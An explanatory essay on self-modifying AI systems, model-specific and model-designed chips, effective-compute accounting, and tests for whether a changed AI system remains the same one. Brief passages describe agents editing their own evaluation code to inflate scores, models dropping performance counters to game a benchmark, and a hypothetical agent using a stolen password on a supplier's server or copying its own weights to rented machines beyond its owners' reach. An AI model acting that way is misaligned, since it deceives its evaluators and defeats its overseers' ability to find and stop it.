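SEAL can't change its architecture, its training code or the method used in the outer loop. It also needs questions with known answers, which someone else has to supply. (A program can also write weights directly, without training examples, as Claude's did in the WeightCode experiments, but those programs edited a different network.)

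### Learning the learning rule

In the systems above, humans wrote the rule that turns training data into new weights. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine find such a rule. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and a learning rule specifies how to adjust its weights afterwards.

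Here the rule is itself a neural network. It takes in a stretch of the agent's recent play, including its actions, its predictions and the rewards. It then produces targets for how likely each action should be, plus targets for some extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. The agent's weights, θ, move towards these targets by gradient descent. An outer loop adjusts the rule's own weights, η, so that agents trained with the rule earn more reward. It does this by multiplying two effects:

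effect of η on reward = effect of η on θ × effect of θ on reward

If raising one of the learning rule's weights by 0.1 raises one of the agent's weights by 0.02, and each 0.01 increase in the agent's weight earns 3 more points, then the change to the rule earns about 6 more points. The full calculation adds up such effects over all the weights and several updates.

The team ran the outer loop with many agents playing 57 Atari games. The resulting rule outscored the human-designed rules they compared it with on those games, and it also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it. Once the outer loop stops, other researchers can use the rule like one written by hand.

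A part that programmers normally write as code has therefore become a set of weights. But the outer loop still adjusts those weights with established, human-designed methods, and it depends on the game score, which none of the agents can change.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had language models write learning code. Their system, HADA, designs optimisers, which are programs that look for the best solution by trying many. For example, an optimiser might search for the most profitable prices for a shop's 20 products, with time to test 10,000 combinations. The optimisers contain a small network that learns to adjust the search as it runs.

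HADA has a task agent that rewrites the optimiser's code, including the network and the way it trains. A "hyper agent" rewrites the prompts of both agents, including its own. After each edit, the system trains the new optimiser and scores it by

(starting value − value found) / (starting value − best possible value)

If the value being minimised starts at 100, the lowest it can go is 20 and the optimiser gets it down to 40, the score is 0.75. Over 100 rounds, HADA turned a deliberately naive design into optimisers that beat recent human-made ones on three kinds of problem.

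HADA, by Yu and colleagues, is unusual in treating all of the project's files as editable, including the evaluation protocol. An agent with that access could raise its score by making the test easier.

### What each system can edit

In this table, "learning rule" means whatever procedure turns experience into changes to the system.

| System | Scaffold | Weights | Training data | Learning rule | Evaluator | Hardware |
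| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel machine (on paper) | Yes | Yes | Yes, except incoming inputs | Yes | Yes, if the old one approves | Can build more |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Hyperagents | Yes | No | No | Yes, except the search process | No | No |
| SEAL | No | Yes | Yes | Some settings | No | No |
| Oh and colleagues' learned rule | Has none | Yes | Only through the agents' own play | Yes | No | No |
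| HADA | Prompts | Only the optimiser's | Yes | Yes | Test code is editable | No |

Parts of these systems change category, which might seem to support the claim that self-modification dissolves the distinction between data, code and hardware. A sentence that SEAL writes starts as output, becomes training data, and ends as a small change to billions of weights. In work by Oh and colleagues, a learning rule moved from code into weights.

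Tan argues more generally that whether something counts as a parameter or as code is a convention that the system's designer sets. A table of rules is a parameter while an interpreter reads it, and becomes code if someone compiles it. A system with enough authority could revise the convention, for instance by moving decisions that need frequent revision to a place where they are easy to change. The hyperagents did something like this on a small scale when they wrote code that kept lessons in a separate memory instead of in the program.

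But the line between code and data moved without disappearing. The memory held the lessons, and the code read them. The experiments also depended on separating the systems' parts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold kept working when the researchers replaced the weights, and the hyperagents' skill at editing was found in one agent's code and not the other's. Neither experiment would have had a clear result if self-modification had removed these distinctions.

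Self-modification breaks the usual link between what a part is and how long it stays the same. In ordinary machine learning, engineers write the code before training, and it stays fixed while the weights change. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed its own code every few hours while its weights stayed fixed, so calling a part "code" doesn't tell the reader whether it is stable. The table is more informative than the labels because it records who or what can change each part.

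### What counts as modifying itself

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a way to compare such changes. Koch separates the rules that produce a system's behaviour, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria that decide which changes to keep. This gives four cases:

- A system acts without changing how it works, like a till with a fixed tax rate.
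- It changes its low-level rules, such as its weights.
- It changes the rules or mechanisms that control other changes, as hyperagents do.
- It revises the criterion by which it judges changes.

Koch puts the Darwin Gödel Machine in the third group and finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system in the fourth. HADA isn't a clear example either. Its agents can edit the test, but the resulting score still determines which versions the search favours.

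Koch also insists on specifying the system's boundary. If an outside program trains a language model, the model has not modified itself, even if the change is large. SEAL counts as self-modifying only if "SEAL" includes the training code and the outer loop, because the model by itself just writes text. Drawing a larger boundary doesn't make the model more able to change itself. Koch separately asks whether a system uses a representation of itself to make the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read their own source code before editing it, whereas gradient descent changes weights without using a representation of the system. Even a deep change can happen without one, as when Oh and colleagues' outer loop adjusted a learning rule.

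Tan instead ranks systems by the highest level of decision an AI may revise. A self-tuning system adjusts settings or weights. A self-rewriting system replaces its own code but keeps its interfaces. A self-architecting system redesigns itself, but humans still set its purpose. Each grade has a weak form, in which a person or a schedule starts the revision, and a strong form, in which the system detects the need for it. On this scale, SEAL is self-tuning. The Darwin Gödel Machine is self-rewriting, but in the weak form, because researchers started the run.

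The ranking assumes that a system that can change a higher level can also change the levels below it. This makes sense for a database, where the code determines which settings exist. It fits the Darwin Gödel Machine badly, since the agent can rewrite its scaffold but can't change the model's weights, which rank lower on the scale and matter more to what the agent can do. Tan could reply that the model is an outside component that the scaffold calls. That may be right, but then the grade depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as Koch says.

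### Whether something has to stay fixed

Every working system in the table has some part that it cannot modify. Perrier argues that this is unavoidable, because whatever does the modifying must stay unmodified at least while it works. Perrier identifies this part as the background needed for proofs of benefit in the Gödel machine, and as the benchmarks in systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Perrier also discusses what happens to a system's identity when it can edit this part too. Koch similarly argues that a system needs some standard that stays fixed while it judges a change, although the standard itself may change later.

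Under these arguments, something must stay fixed during each change, but no one part has to stay fixed forever. For example, if a country's constitution allows amendments by a two-thirds vote, its parliament can raise the threshold to three quarters, but it must pass that change under the two-thirds rule. The Gödel machine can replace its utility function in the same way. So Perrier's description is right for any single rewrite, but most of the background could change over the machine's lifetime.

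The working systems kept their evaluators permanently fixed by choice. Zhang and colleagues did so in the hyperagent experiments partly for stability and safety, though in preliminary tests they let agents edit another part of the outer process, the rule for picking parents. Caution about evaluators is justified because a self-editing program without an independent one can keep changing without improving. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

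Tan asks who verifies the checking procedure after the system has rewritten it. The proposed answer is to require that any new procedure come with an argument, which a human can audit, that it still protects what the old one protected. This would limit the system to redesigns that people can understand. It would also keep a person as the last fixed part, though only by rule, not by mathematical necessity.

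### Models that work on their successors

AI companies also use models to help make new models, but most of this is not self-modification in the sense used in the table. When an agent repairs the training code for the next model, its own weights don't change. The next model gets a separate weights file, and the old model can stay in use. The agent has therefore helped to build something else. If we instead count the whole company as the system, including its staff, models and computers, then it has modified itself, but software companies were already doing that when humans wrote all the code.

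An agent probably comes closest to editing itself when it works on code that serves models, since the same software may be running the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the script that trains its language model. They did not attempt this because such training takes so much computing. If the agent then ran on the new weights, it would have changed its weights as well as its code.

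## How models become tied to hardware, design it and acquire it

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold doesn't change the chips it runs on, and it rarely matters which chips those are. The same weights file gives nearly the same answers on many kinds of chip. Some engineers have started tying models to particular hardware to save energy or gain speed. Models now also help design chips, and an agent with a budget can rent more machines during a task.

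### Why weights can move between chips

A chip's instruction set is the list of operations that software can have it perform, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Manufacturers can redesign the circuits behind an operation as long as software gets the same result. For this reason, Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, treats the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware. Software libraries separate language models further from the hardware by translating the models' multiplications and additions into the instructions of each kind of chip. A company that moves a model from Nvidia's chips to AMD's has to change the library but can keep the weights.

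The answers differ slightly because chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and it loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel, and different generations of GPU split them differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, trace differences in models' output to this variation. Most of these differences are too small to notice. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can determine which one the model produces, and every later token depends on that one.

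Engineers can remove most of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of requests processed together, and found that using 32 bits per number rather than the usual 16 largely solved the problem. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the additions, so that it depends only on the size of the calculation. The layers that do most of a model's multiplying then gave results identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia chips.

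### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, deliberately gave up this separation. The experiment used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small circuits called cells, whose connections a user can change by loading a file. The chip had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the chip had none. The task was hard without one because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while a cycle of even the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

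Nobody designed the circuit. A program on an ordinary PC searched for it:

1. It generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string specified the connections and functions of 100 cells in one corner of the chip.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second tones and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two pitches.
3. It kept the best string, produced 49 new ones by recombining and randomly altering good strings, and tested again.

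After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit did the job perfectly. Thompson then held cells at a constant value, one after another, and found that only 32 mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse without them. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

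Anyone can copy the 1,800 bits exactly, but the circuit's behaviour is harder to copy because the bits specify only the connections, and the behaviour also depends on the silicon. Thompson tested this by loading the strings into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another string in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and after 100 more rounds the search had a perfect circuit again. Thompson raised the possibility that the circuit would work on only one chip, but this test doesn't prove it, although people sometimes retell the experiment as if it did.

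Ordinary chip designers avoid such effects by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how they interact, so that every voltage can be treated as a 0 or a 1. In Abbott's account of the bit, software starts at this point. The restrictions leave some of the silicon's capabilities unused, but they let the same file work on every copy of the chip. Thompson hoped to use more of those capabilities and still get circuits that worked on every chip. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures, and keep only the circuits that worked on all of them.

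### Weights that die with the machine

In 2022, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed saving energy by giving up portability for neural networks as well. A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching hundreds of transistors fully on or off. An analogue circuit can represent an input as a voltage and a weight as a conductance, which is how easily a component lets current through. The resulting current is the product of the two, so a voltage of 2 across a conductance of 3 gives a current of 6. Currents that meet in one wire add together, which sums the products.

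No two analogue components are quite alike. If a conductance that should be 3 is 3.1, training on that machine can adjust other weights to compensate. Those adjustments are wrong on a second machine, whose components have different errors. In a passage that Kleiner quotes, Hinton writes that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what the network has learned is lost when the machine breaks.

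Such machines would also need a different way to learn. Backpropagation requires an exact account of what the network calculated, which nobody has for a circuit with unknown irregularities. Hinton therefore suggested the forward-forward algorithm, which adjusts each layer using only signals passing forwards through the network. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) extends it and identifies analogue and brain-like chips as promising hardware for it. The paper's networks were simulated, though, so their weights could still be copied from one computer to another.

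Giving up copying would make training more expensive. A company can now train a model once and run it on a hundred thousand chips. With mortal computation, the company would have to train every machine separately, or have each new machine learn by imitating the answers of one that is already trained. It also couldn't speed up training by having thousands of machines calculate changes to one shared set of weights.

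Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. The modest reading is that a mortal computation is an ordinary calculation that no programmer knows in full, and the stronger one is that it uses physical properties that go beyond what a Turing machine does. The modest reading is enough to explain Thompson's circuit, because someone with the right equations could presumably simulate its physics. The circuit also suggests that mortality is a matter of degree. Adapting it to a new corner of the chip took 100 rounds, about a fortieth of the original search. The amount of retraining needed after a move would be a practical measure of how closely a program is tied to its machine.

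### Chips that build in part of the model

Companies that tie models to chips have mostly built part of the model into ordinary digital circuits instead. A GPU has no part of the model built in. Software supplies the architecture, and the GPU fetches the weights from separate memory chips at every step. Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled in June 2026, is specialised for language models, but OpenAI (2026) says it can run all of them.

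This flexibility uses a lot of energy. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) calculated the least energy needed to produce one token with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, at a context of about 16,000 tokens. Each new token takes 3.6 billion steps of multiplying and adding, which comes to 0.89 millijoules at the energy per step they measured in a detailed circuit simulation. An Nvidia B300, a current data-centre GPU, used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user, or 1,120 times as much. With sixteen users sharing the chip, this fell to 347 millijoules, but each user waited three times as long. Most of the excess energy goes on moving weights and stored context in and out of memory, and on the layers of software between the model and the circuits.

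Their company, Exstill, plans a chip that fixes one architecture in its circuits and stores the weights and each user's context beside the arithmetic circuits. The operator can still load new weights, so the same chip could switch from screening messages for safety to answering questions about finance. Exstill chose the architecture and circuits together by evaluating more than ten million complete designs. The chip has not yet been manufactured, but Exstill estimates that it would produce each user's tokens 110 times as fast as a B300 serving the same twelve users, with 690 times less energy. It also estimates that carefully tuned software on the B300 would roughly halve these ratios.

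Other designs build in the weights too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, complain that GPUs handle models as changing data, although a company may run one model for a year. Their design holds GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, each of which can have only 16 different values. For each output, the chip has 16 collection points, one for each value. A wire takes every input to the point that matches its weight, the chip adds up what arrives there, and it multiplies the total once. If the inputs 2, 5 and 1 all have a weight of 3, the chip calculates

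3 × (2 + 5 + 1) = 24

instead of three separate products. No memory cell contains the number 3. The weight consists of where the wire goes.

Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, describes a similar plan as treating weights "not as data, but as physical circuit topology". If a weight is fixed at 0.375, for example, a circuit can multiply a number by it by adding a quarter of the number to an eighth of it. Halving a binary number only shifts its digits one place, which needs no circuitry beyond wires. Li estimates that this multiplication needs 16 logic gates, compared with 250 for a circuit that can multiply any two numbers. A partial evaluator makes the same kind of saving when it turns a general program for powers into x × x × x. In Li's tests on an FPGA, however, fixing the weights reduced the circuitry by a factor of 1.8, rather than the 4.9 that the simulation predicted.

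A start-up called Taalas has made a working chip of this kind. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, holds Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* compares this with about 230 on Nvidia's H200, an older GPU, and reports almost 16,000 in a test of the public demonstration. The electronics news site CNX Software got similar speeds on ordinary questions. Part of the gain comes from storing the weights in as few as 3 bits each, which Taalas admits makes the answers somewhat worse.

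On 6 August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD wants to use Taalas's chips alongside GPUs. Each new model needs a new chip, but Taalas says that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, and that it needs about two months to reach tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory.

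| Chip | Architecture | Weights | How to change the weights | Stage in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GPU | Loaded | Loaded | Load a file | In wide use |
| Exstill's design | Built in | Loaded | Load a file | Estimates from circuit simulations |
| HC1 | Built in | Built in, apart from adapters | Redesign two layers and make new chips | Working demonstrator |
| Hardwired-Neurons | Built in | Built in | Make new chips, at an estimated $44.3 million | Estimates from chip layouts |

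Building the weights into a chip moves their binding time from when an operator loads a file to when a factory makes the chip. Moor defined software by what a person can change, so by his definition the weights of an HC1 would be hardware to everyone who buys one. Changing the weights then means making new chips, which is expensive, but the cost may be falling. Liu and colleagues estimate that building GPT-oss directly into chips would need $6 billion of photomasks, the stencils that print a chip's layers. Putting the weights in the upper layers of wiring lets all 16 chips in their system share most of the stencils, which brings the cost of the first version down to $184 million.

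Hardwired weights are nearly the opposite of Hinton's mortal ones, which the owner of an analogue machine could keep training but couldn't copy. The owner of an HC1 can't change its weights, but destroying the chip wouldn't destroy Llama 3.1 8B, because thousands of files contain the same weights.

Hardwiring a model's weights doesn't completely determine its behaviour. The HC1 accepts LoRA adapters and different context lengths. In the subliminal-learning experiments, the smallest kind of adapter was enough to give a model a new favourite animal. A buyer who wants a model that nobody can alter therefore also needs to know who can load adapters and who writes the context.

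### Whether algorithms and hardware can get separate credit

Exstill's figures also show how hard it can be to divide the credit for an improvement. With Qwen3-1.7B unchanged, its design would use about 3 thousandths of a joule per token, some 330 times less than the B300 with one user. Redesigning the model to suit the chip brings this down to 0.52, a further factor of nearly six. A developer who started with the model would have credited it differently. The redesign removes two thirds of the arithmetic, but arithmetic accounts for less than a thousandth of the B300's energy, so this saving would hardly show on a GPU. (A model that needed less data movement could still help.)

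Forecasters face the same problem when they ask why AI has improved. They often use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

E = A × C

Here C is the amount of computation used for training, measured in FLOP, and A is the algorithm's efficiency relative to an older one. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, A is 3, and training with 10²⁴ FLOP gives the performance that the old method would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach.

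The formula separates algorithms from hardware only if A stays the same when C changes. Suppose instead that a new algorithm is twice as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and that this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The table gives effective compute in units of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| | Training with 10¹⁶ FLOP | Training with 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old algorithm | 1 | 100 |
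| New algorithm | 2 | 800 |

A laboratory that changes both its algorithm and its amount of computing goes from 1 to 800. If it changes the algorithm first, the algorithm contributes a factor of 2 and the extra computing a factor of 400. If it buys the computing first, the computing contributes a factor of 100 and the algorithm a factor of 8. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the gain was due to the algorithm.

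Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that language models have developed in much this way. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. Together, the changes they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient, and others taken from published work added a further factor of less than 10.

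They then compared algorithms at several scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another, was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one that took more computing to reach. If the trend continues, the advantage is far larger at the scale of 2023's models, where they estimate that algorithms were 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data account for 88% of this gain, counting each doubling equally. Both changes bring larger gains to developers with more computing.

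The measured rate of improvement also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique in which each token passes through only part of the network. The algorithm appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but shows no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage is always a factor of 2.

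The earlier estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which treated such changes with scale as negligible because including them hardly improved its statistical model's fit to data on published models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the simple formula refuted. Epoch AI finds the evidence for scale-dependence fairly persuasive, but objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions are about models trained with around 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

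Gundlach and colleagues could also have erred in the other direction and understated how much depends on computing. They assumed that mixture of experts gives an advantage of a factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage grows with scale and is well above that.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the measurements but question what they imply about the future. In an extreme case, effective compute might follow

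E = min(A, C) × C

so that better algorithms are useless without the computing to match. With C stuck at 10, E reaches 100 when A is 10 and stays there however far A rises. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their employers kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount, and past data can't show how many of those exist.

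Computing also affects which ideas researchers find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances have needed a lot of computing to develop and test. The type of chip matters too. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) applies the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which research ideas succeed partly because they suit the available machines. Backpropagation consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which AI chips do well. Methods closer to how brains learn run inefficiently on the same chips, so a fair comparison might need different hardware, which is partly why Hinton's proposal is hard to assess.

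A covers everything that makes training more efficient apart from the amount of computing, so it wouldn't be a measure of code even without these problems. Epoch AI suspects that most of it is better data. A developer can still use the formula to measure how much computing a new algorithm saves compared with a stated older one, at a stated scale and with the same data. But a laboratory with a thousandth of the computing could infer very little from the result about what it would gain.

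### Models that help design chips

Chip designers have used machine learning for years. Google's AlphaChip, which learns by trying many arrangements, decides where to place blocks of circuitry on a chip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip has laid out more of each new generation of Google's AI chips than of the one before. Engineers design the circuit blocks, but language models have started to rewrite them.

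Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a specialised programming language, and other software turns the description into a layout. A model that can edit code can therefore edit a chip's design until the chip is manufactured. OpenAI and Broadcom took the Jalapeño chip from first design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that changes proposed by models had reduced the circuit area of two main parts of the chip by about 13% and 10%. One redesigned multiplier was 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the manufactured chips confirmed that the changes worked.

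OpenAI's models also improved AMD's main GPU design by up to 14% on combined measures of power, speed and area, although AMD's engineers had already optimised it heavily. OpenAI calls this about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacture.

In the AMD work, the model used verification software from Synopsys, which makes chip-design tools, to check that each rewritten block still behaved as before. Programs therefore work the same way on the chip, except that they may run faster or use less power. This kind of editing is safer than most of the changes coding agents make to themselves, because software can thoroughly check that a block's behavior hasn't changed. The boundary between hardware and software also stays at the instruction set.

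Another OpenAI test gave models more freedom. They had to make two small open-source processors faster, either by editing the existing design or by starting again from written requirements. All five models did better when they started again. OpenAI suggests that this was partly because they could leave out features that did little for the score, such as counters that monitor performance. As with self-editing software, the test determined which features were kept, though a human customer might have wanted the counters.

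Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that people remained responsible for Jalapeño's architecture. People had a smaller role in designing Redwood, an AI chip that the start-up Architect Labs presented in August 2026. Buntz's *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) reports that two human architects drafted a specification, and the company's AI system generated the design from it in less than two weeks. According to Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the system also wrote the tests, drivers and low-level software. Redwood then ran a Qwen model, which helped design the next version of Redwood.

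This is a real feedback loop, but no factory has made a Redwood chip. The design runs on an AMD FPGA. The company claims Redwood would be 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, while using about 47% less power. It bases this on the Jetson's measured performance and Redwood's projected performance if Samsung manufactured it.

If hardware is what nobody can change by loading something new, Redwood is also not yet hardware. Like Thompson's circuit, it is a file that configures someone else's chip, so Architect Labs could change the specification, check the new design and have it running in under 48 hours. A manufactured chip would have taken months. Unlike Thompson's file, Redwood's should work on any copy of the same FPGA, because it follows the rules of digital design.

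The Qwen model did not modify itself, because its weights stayed the same throughout. An agent that repairs the training code for its successor does not modify itself either. If the next version of Redwood is faster, the same weights will produce the same text sooner.

### More machines for the same weights

A model can also gain hardware without anyone designing a new chip. Extra machines leave its weights as they were, but let it run more copies, work for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a working program at each attempt, and a test can recognise a program that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

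1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% for 10 attempts and more than 99% for 50. Without the test, the extra attempts help much less, because nobody knows which program to keep. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, they don't help at all.

The returns also diminish. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run, and progress may level off at a different point for other tasks and newer models.

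At AI companies, people have made the large decisions about who gets machines. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. But an agent with a payment card and internet access can rent servers itself. Each chip's circuits are still fixed at the factory, but the agent can now change the number of chips working on its task from one minute to the next.

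This makes it harder to say what hardware the agent runs on. Suppose the shop's pricing agent uses a model in its developer's data centre, while the scaffold runs on a server in the shop. The agent then rents 20 machines to simulate how customers would respond to new prices. None of the 20 holds the model's weights, so by one standard the agent's hardware hasn't changed. By another it has, because the agent controls what those machines do and needs them to finish the job. An engineer can ignore the rented machines when locating the model, but has to count them when working out what the agent can do or how to stop everything it has started.

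If the agent rents machines, the rental company knows which ones it is using and can switch them off. If the agent instead used a stolen password to run the simulations on a supplier's server, there might be no list of all the machines it was using. The supplier could shut the server down but wouldn't know there was a reason to, and the shop's owner could stop the scaffold without knowing that the server was still running. The boundary would then be unclear in a more serious way, because even people who agreed on a definition might be unable to find all the machines inside it.

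An agent that could get hold of its own weights could also run the model on the new machines. GPT-oss 120B takes up roughly 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which a fast connection can send in about a minute. The receiving machines would need enough memory, but not the same kind of chip. Building the weights into a chip would make copying them harder. Li estimates that extracting a model from such hardware would cost more than $50,000 and require specialised equipment, compared with about $2,000 for copying it from ordinary memory. This protects a model only if its weights aren't available elsewhere, and Meta has already put the weights of the model in Taalas's HC1 online.

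## Tests for whether a changed system is still the same one

If an agent copies itself to rented machines and each copy keeps its own notes, the copies soon behave differently. Anyone who wants to switch off "the agent" then has to decide which copies count as the agent. This is difficult partly because "the same" can mean either exactly alike or one and the same thing. Two new copies of a book are exactly alike but separate, whereas a child and the adult she becomes are one person despite being very different.

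### An instance, a model and a line of versions

The answer also depends on whether someone is comparing instances, models or lines of versions. An instance is one run of a program on particular machines. A model consists of weights and an architecture, and can have any number of instances. A line of versions is a series that people treat as stages of one thing, like the yearly editions of a tax guide. Restarting a chatbot ends an instance but doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning the chatbot produces a different model, which can still belong to the same line.

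*What Is AI, and If So, How Many?* (Rosengrün, 2023) shows what can go wrong without these distinctions. Suppose AIs have minds and moral rights, and an AI is a running program. Then every restart kills one individual and creates another. Someone might reply that a restart is more like waking from a coma, but Rosengrün answers that this fails once a programmer has edited the code, because the new program overwrites the old one. Rosengrün treats the absurdity as a problem for people who say that AIs have minds, but it is at least as good a reason for them to specify whether they mean an instance, a model or a line.

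*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, considers model types, instances and shared goals as possible units. It proposes counting agents by looking for coherent sets of beliefs and desires. This method is hard to apply because nobody can identify beliefs from a model's weights, and because systems from different companies can work together closely.

### Five tests and their counterexamples

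In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, workers replace a ship's planks one by one until none is original. In a later version, someone builds a second ship from the old planks. Rosengrün moves the puzzle to a computer. Theseus has written a maze-solving AI called Minotaur. His friend Ariadne replaces his hard drive, motherboard and graphics card, copies all his files to the new drive, and puts old parts in her own computer. Then she starts the Minotaur still on the old drive. The question is which Minotaur is the original.

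If sameness depends on physical parts, Ariadne's has the better claim. This test works well for identifying a stolen laptop. In its strict form, though, an object becomes a new one when any part is replaced, so only things that never change physically could last, as Ferrario (2025) points out in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The test also works poorly for a chatbot, because a data centre may send a user's successive requests to different machines.

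Another test is whether the code and weights match bit for bit. Engineers can check this easily, and both Minotaurs pass. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* uses the test to define an imaginary "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its code equals its original code and 0 otherwise. In one example, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it, and the restored agent still passes. But the agent would score 0 from then on if someone corrected a single typo in its code. And because all copies pass, the test can't be used to determine which of a thousand instances sent an email.

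The test of unbroken descent allows for change. A new version counts as the same system if someone made it by copying or editing the previous one, which is why most people think a ship survives gradual repair. But both Minotaurs descend from Theseus's original. If Ariadne edits hers, the two are different programs, so they can't both be the same system as the original. The test also sets no limit on change, so after enough edits Minotaur could be a program for filing tax returns and still count as the same system.

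A maze solver keeps its function even if a programmer rewrites it completely. However, two companies' maze solvers also share a function, and nobody would call them one program. The result also depends on how broadly the function is described. Ferrario notes that a broad function such as prediction would group medical software with military targeting software.

The remaining test, measured behaviour, is closest to what users care about and requires no knowledge of the system's internals. But it covers only some inputs. In the subliminal-learning experiments, a student model could have passed any number of arithmetic tests before and after training without anyone noticing its new preference for owls.

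### Why "similar enough" can't define sameness

Small differences in rounding can change a model's answers, so a test of behaviour has to allow some differences. Suppose two versions count as the same if they differ on at most 5 of 100 test questions, and each update changes the answers to 2 questions that no earlier update affected. Each version then counts as the same as the one before it, but after three updates the model differs from the original on 6 questions, so it no longer counts as the same as the original.

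Sameness has to be transitive. If A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Similarity within a limit isn't transitive, so it can't be the test for sameness. Updates that each stay within the limit can add up to a change that exceeds it. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because smaller updates would add up in the same way.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, run into this problem. They treat two states of an agent as equivalent if every attribute has stayed within a set distance, and they assume that this relation is transitive. It can be for some unusual measures of distance, but not for a count of changed answers. Their persistence score compares each session only with the next. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is the average of

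1 − (distance to the next session) / (largest distance between any two sessions)

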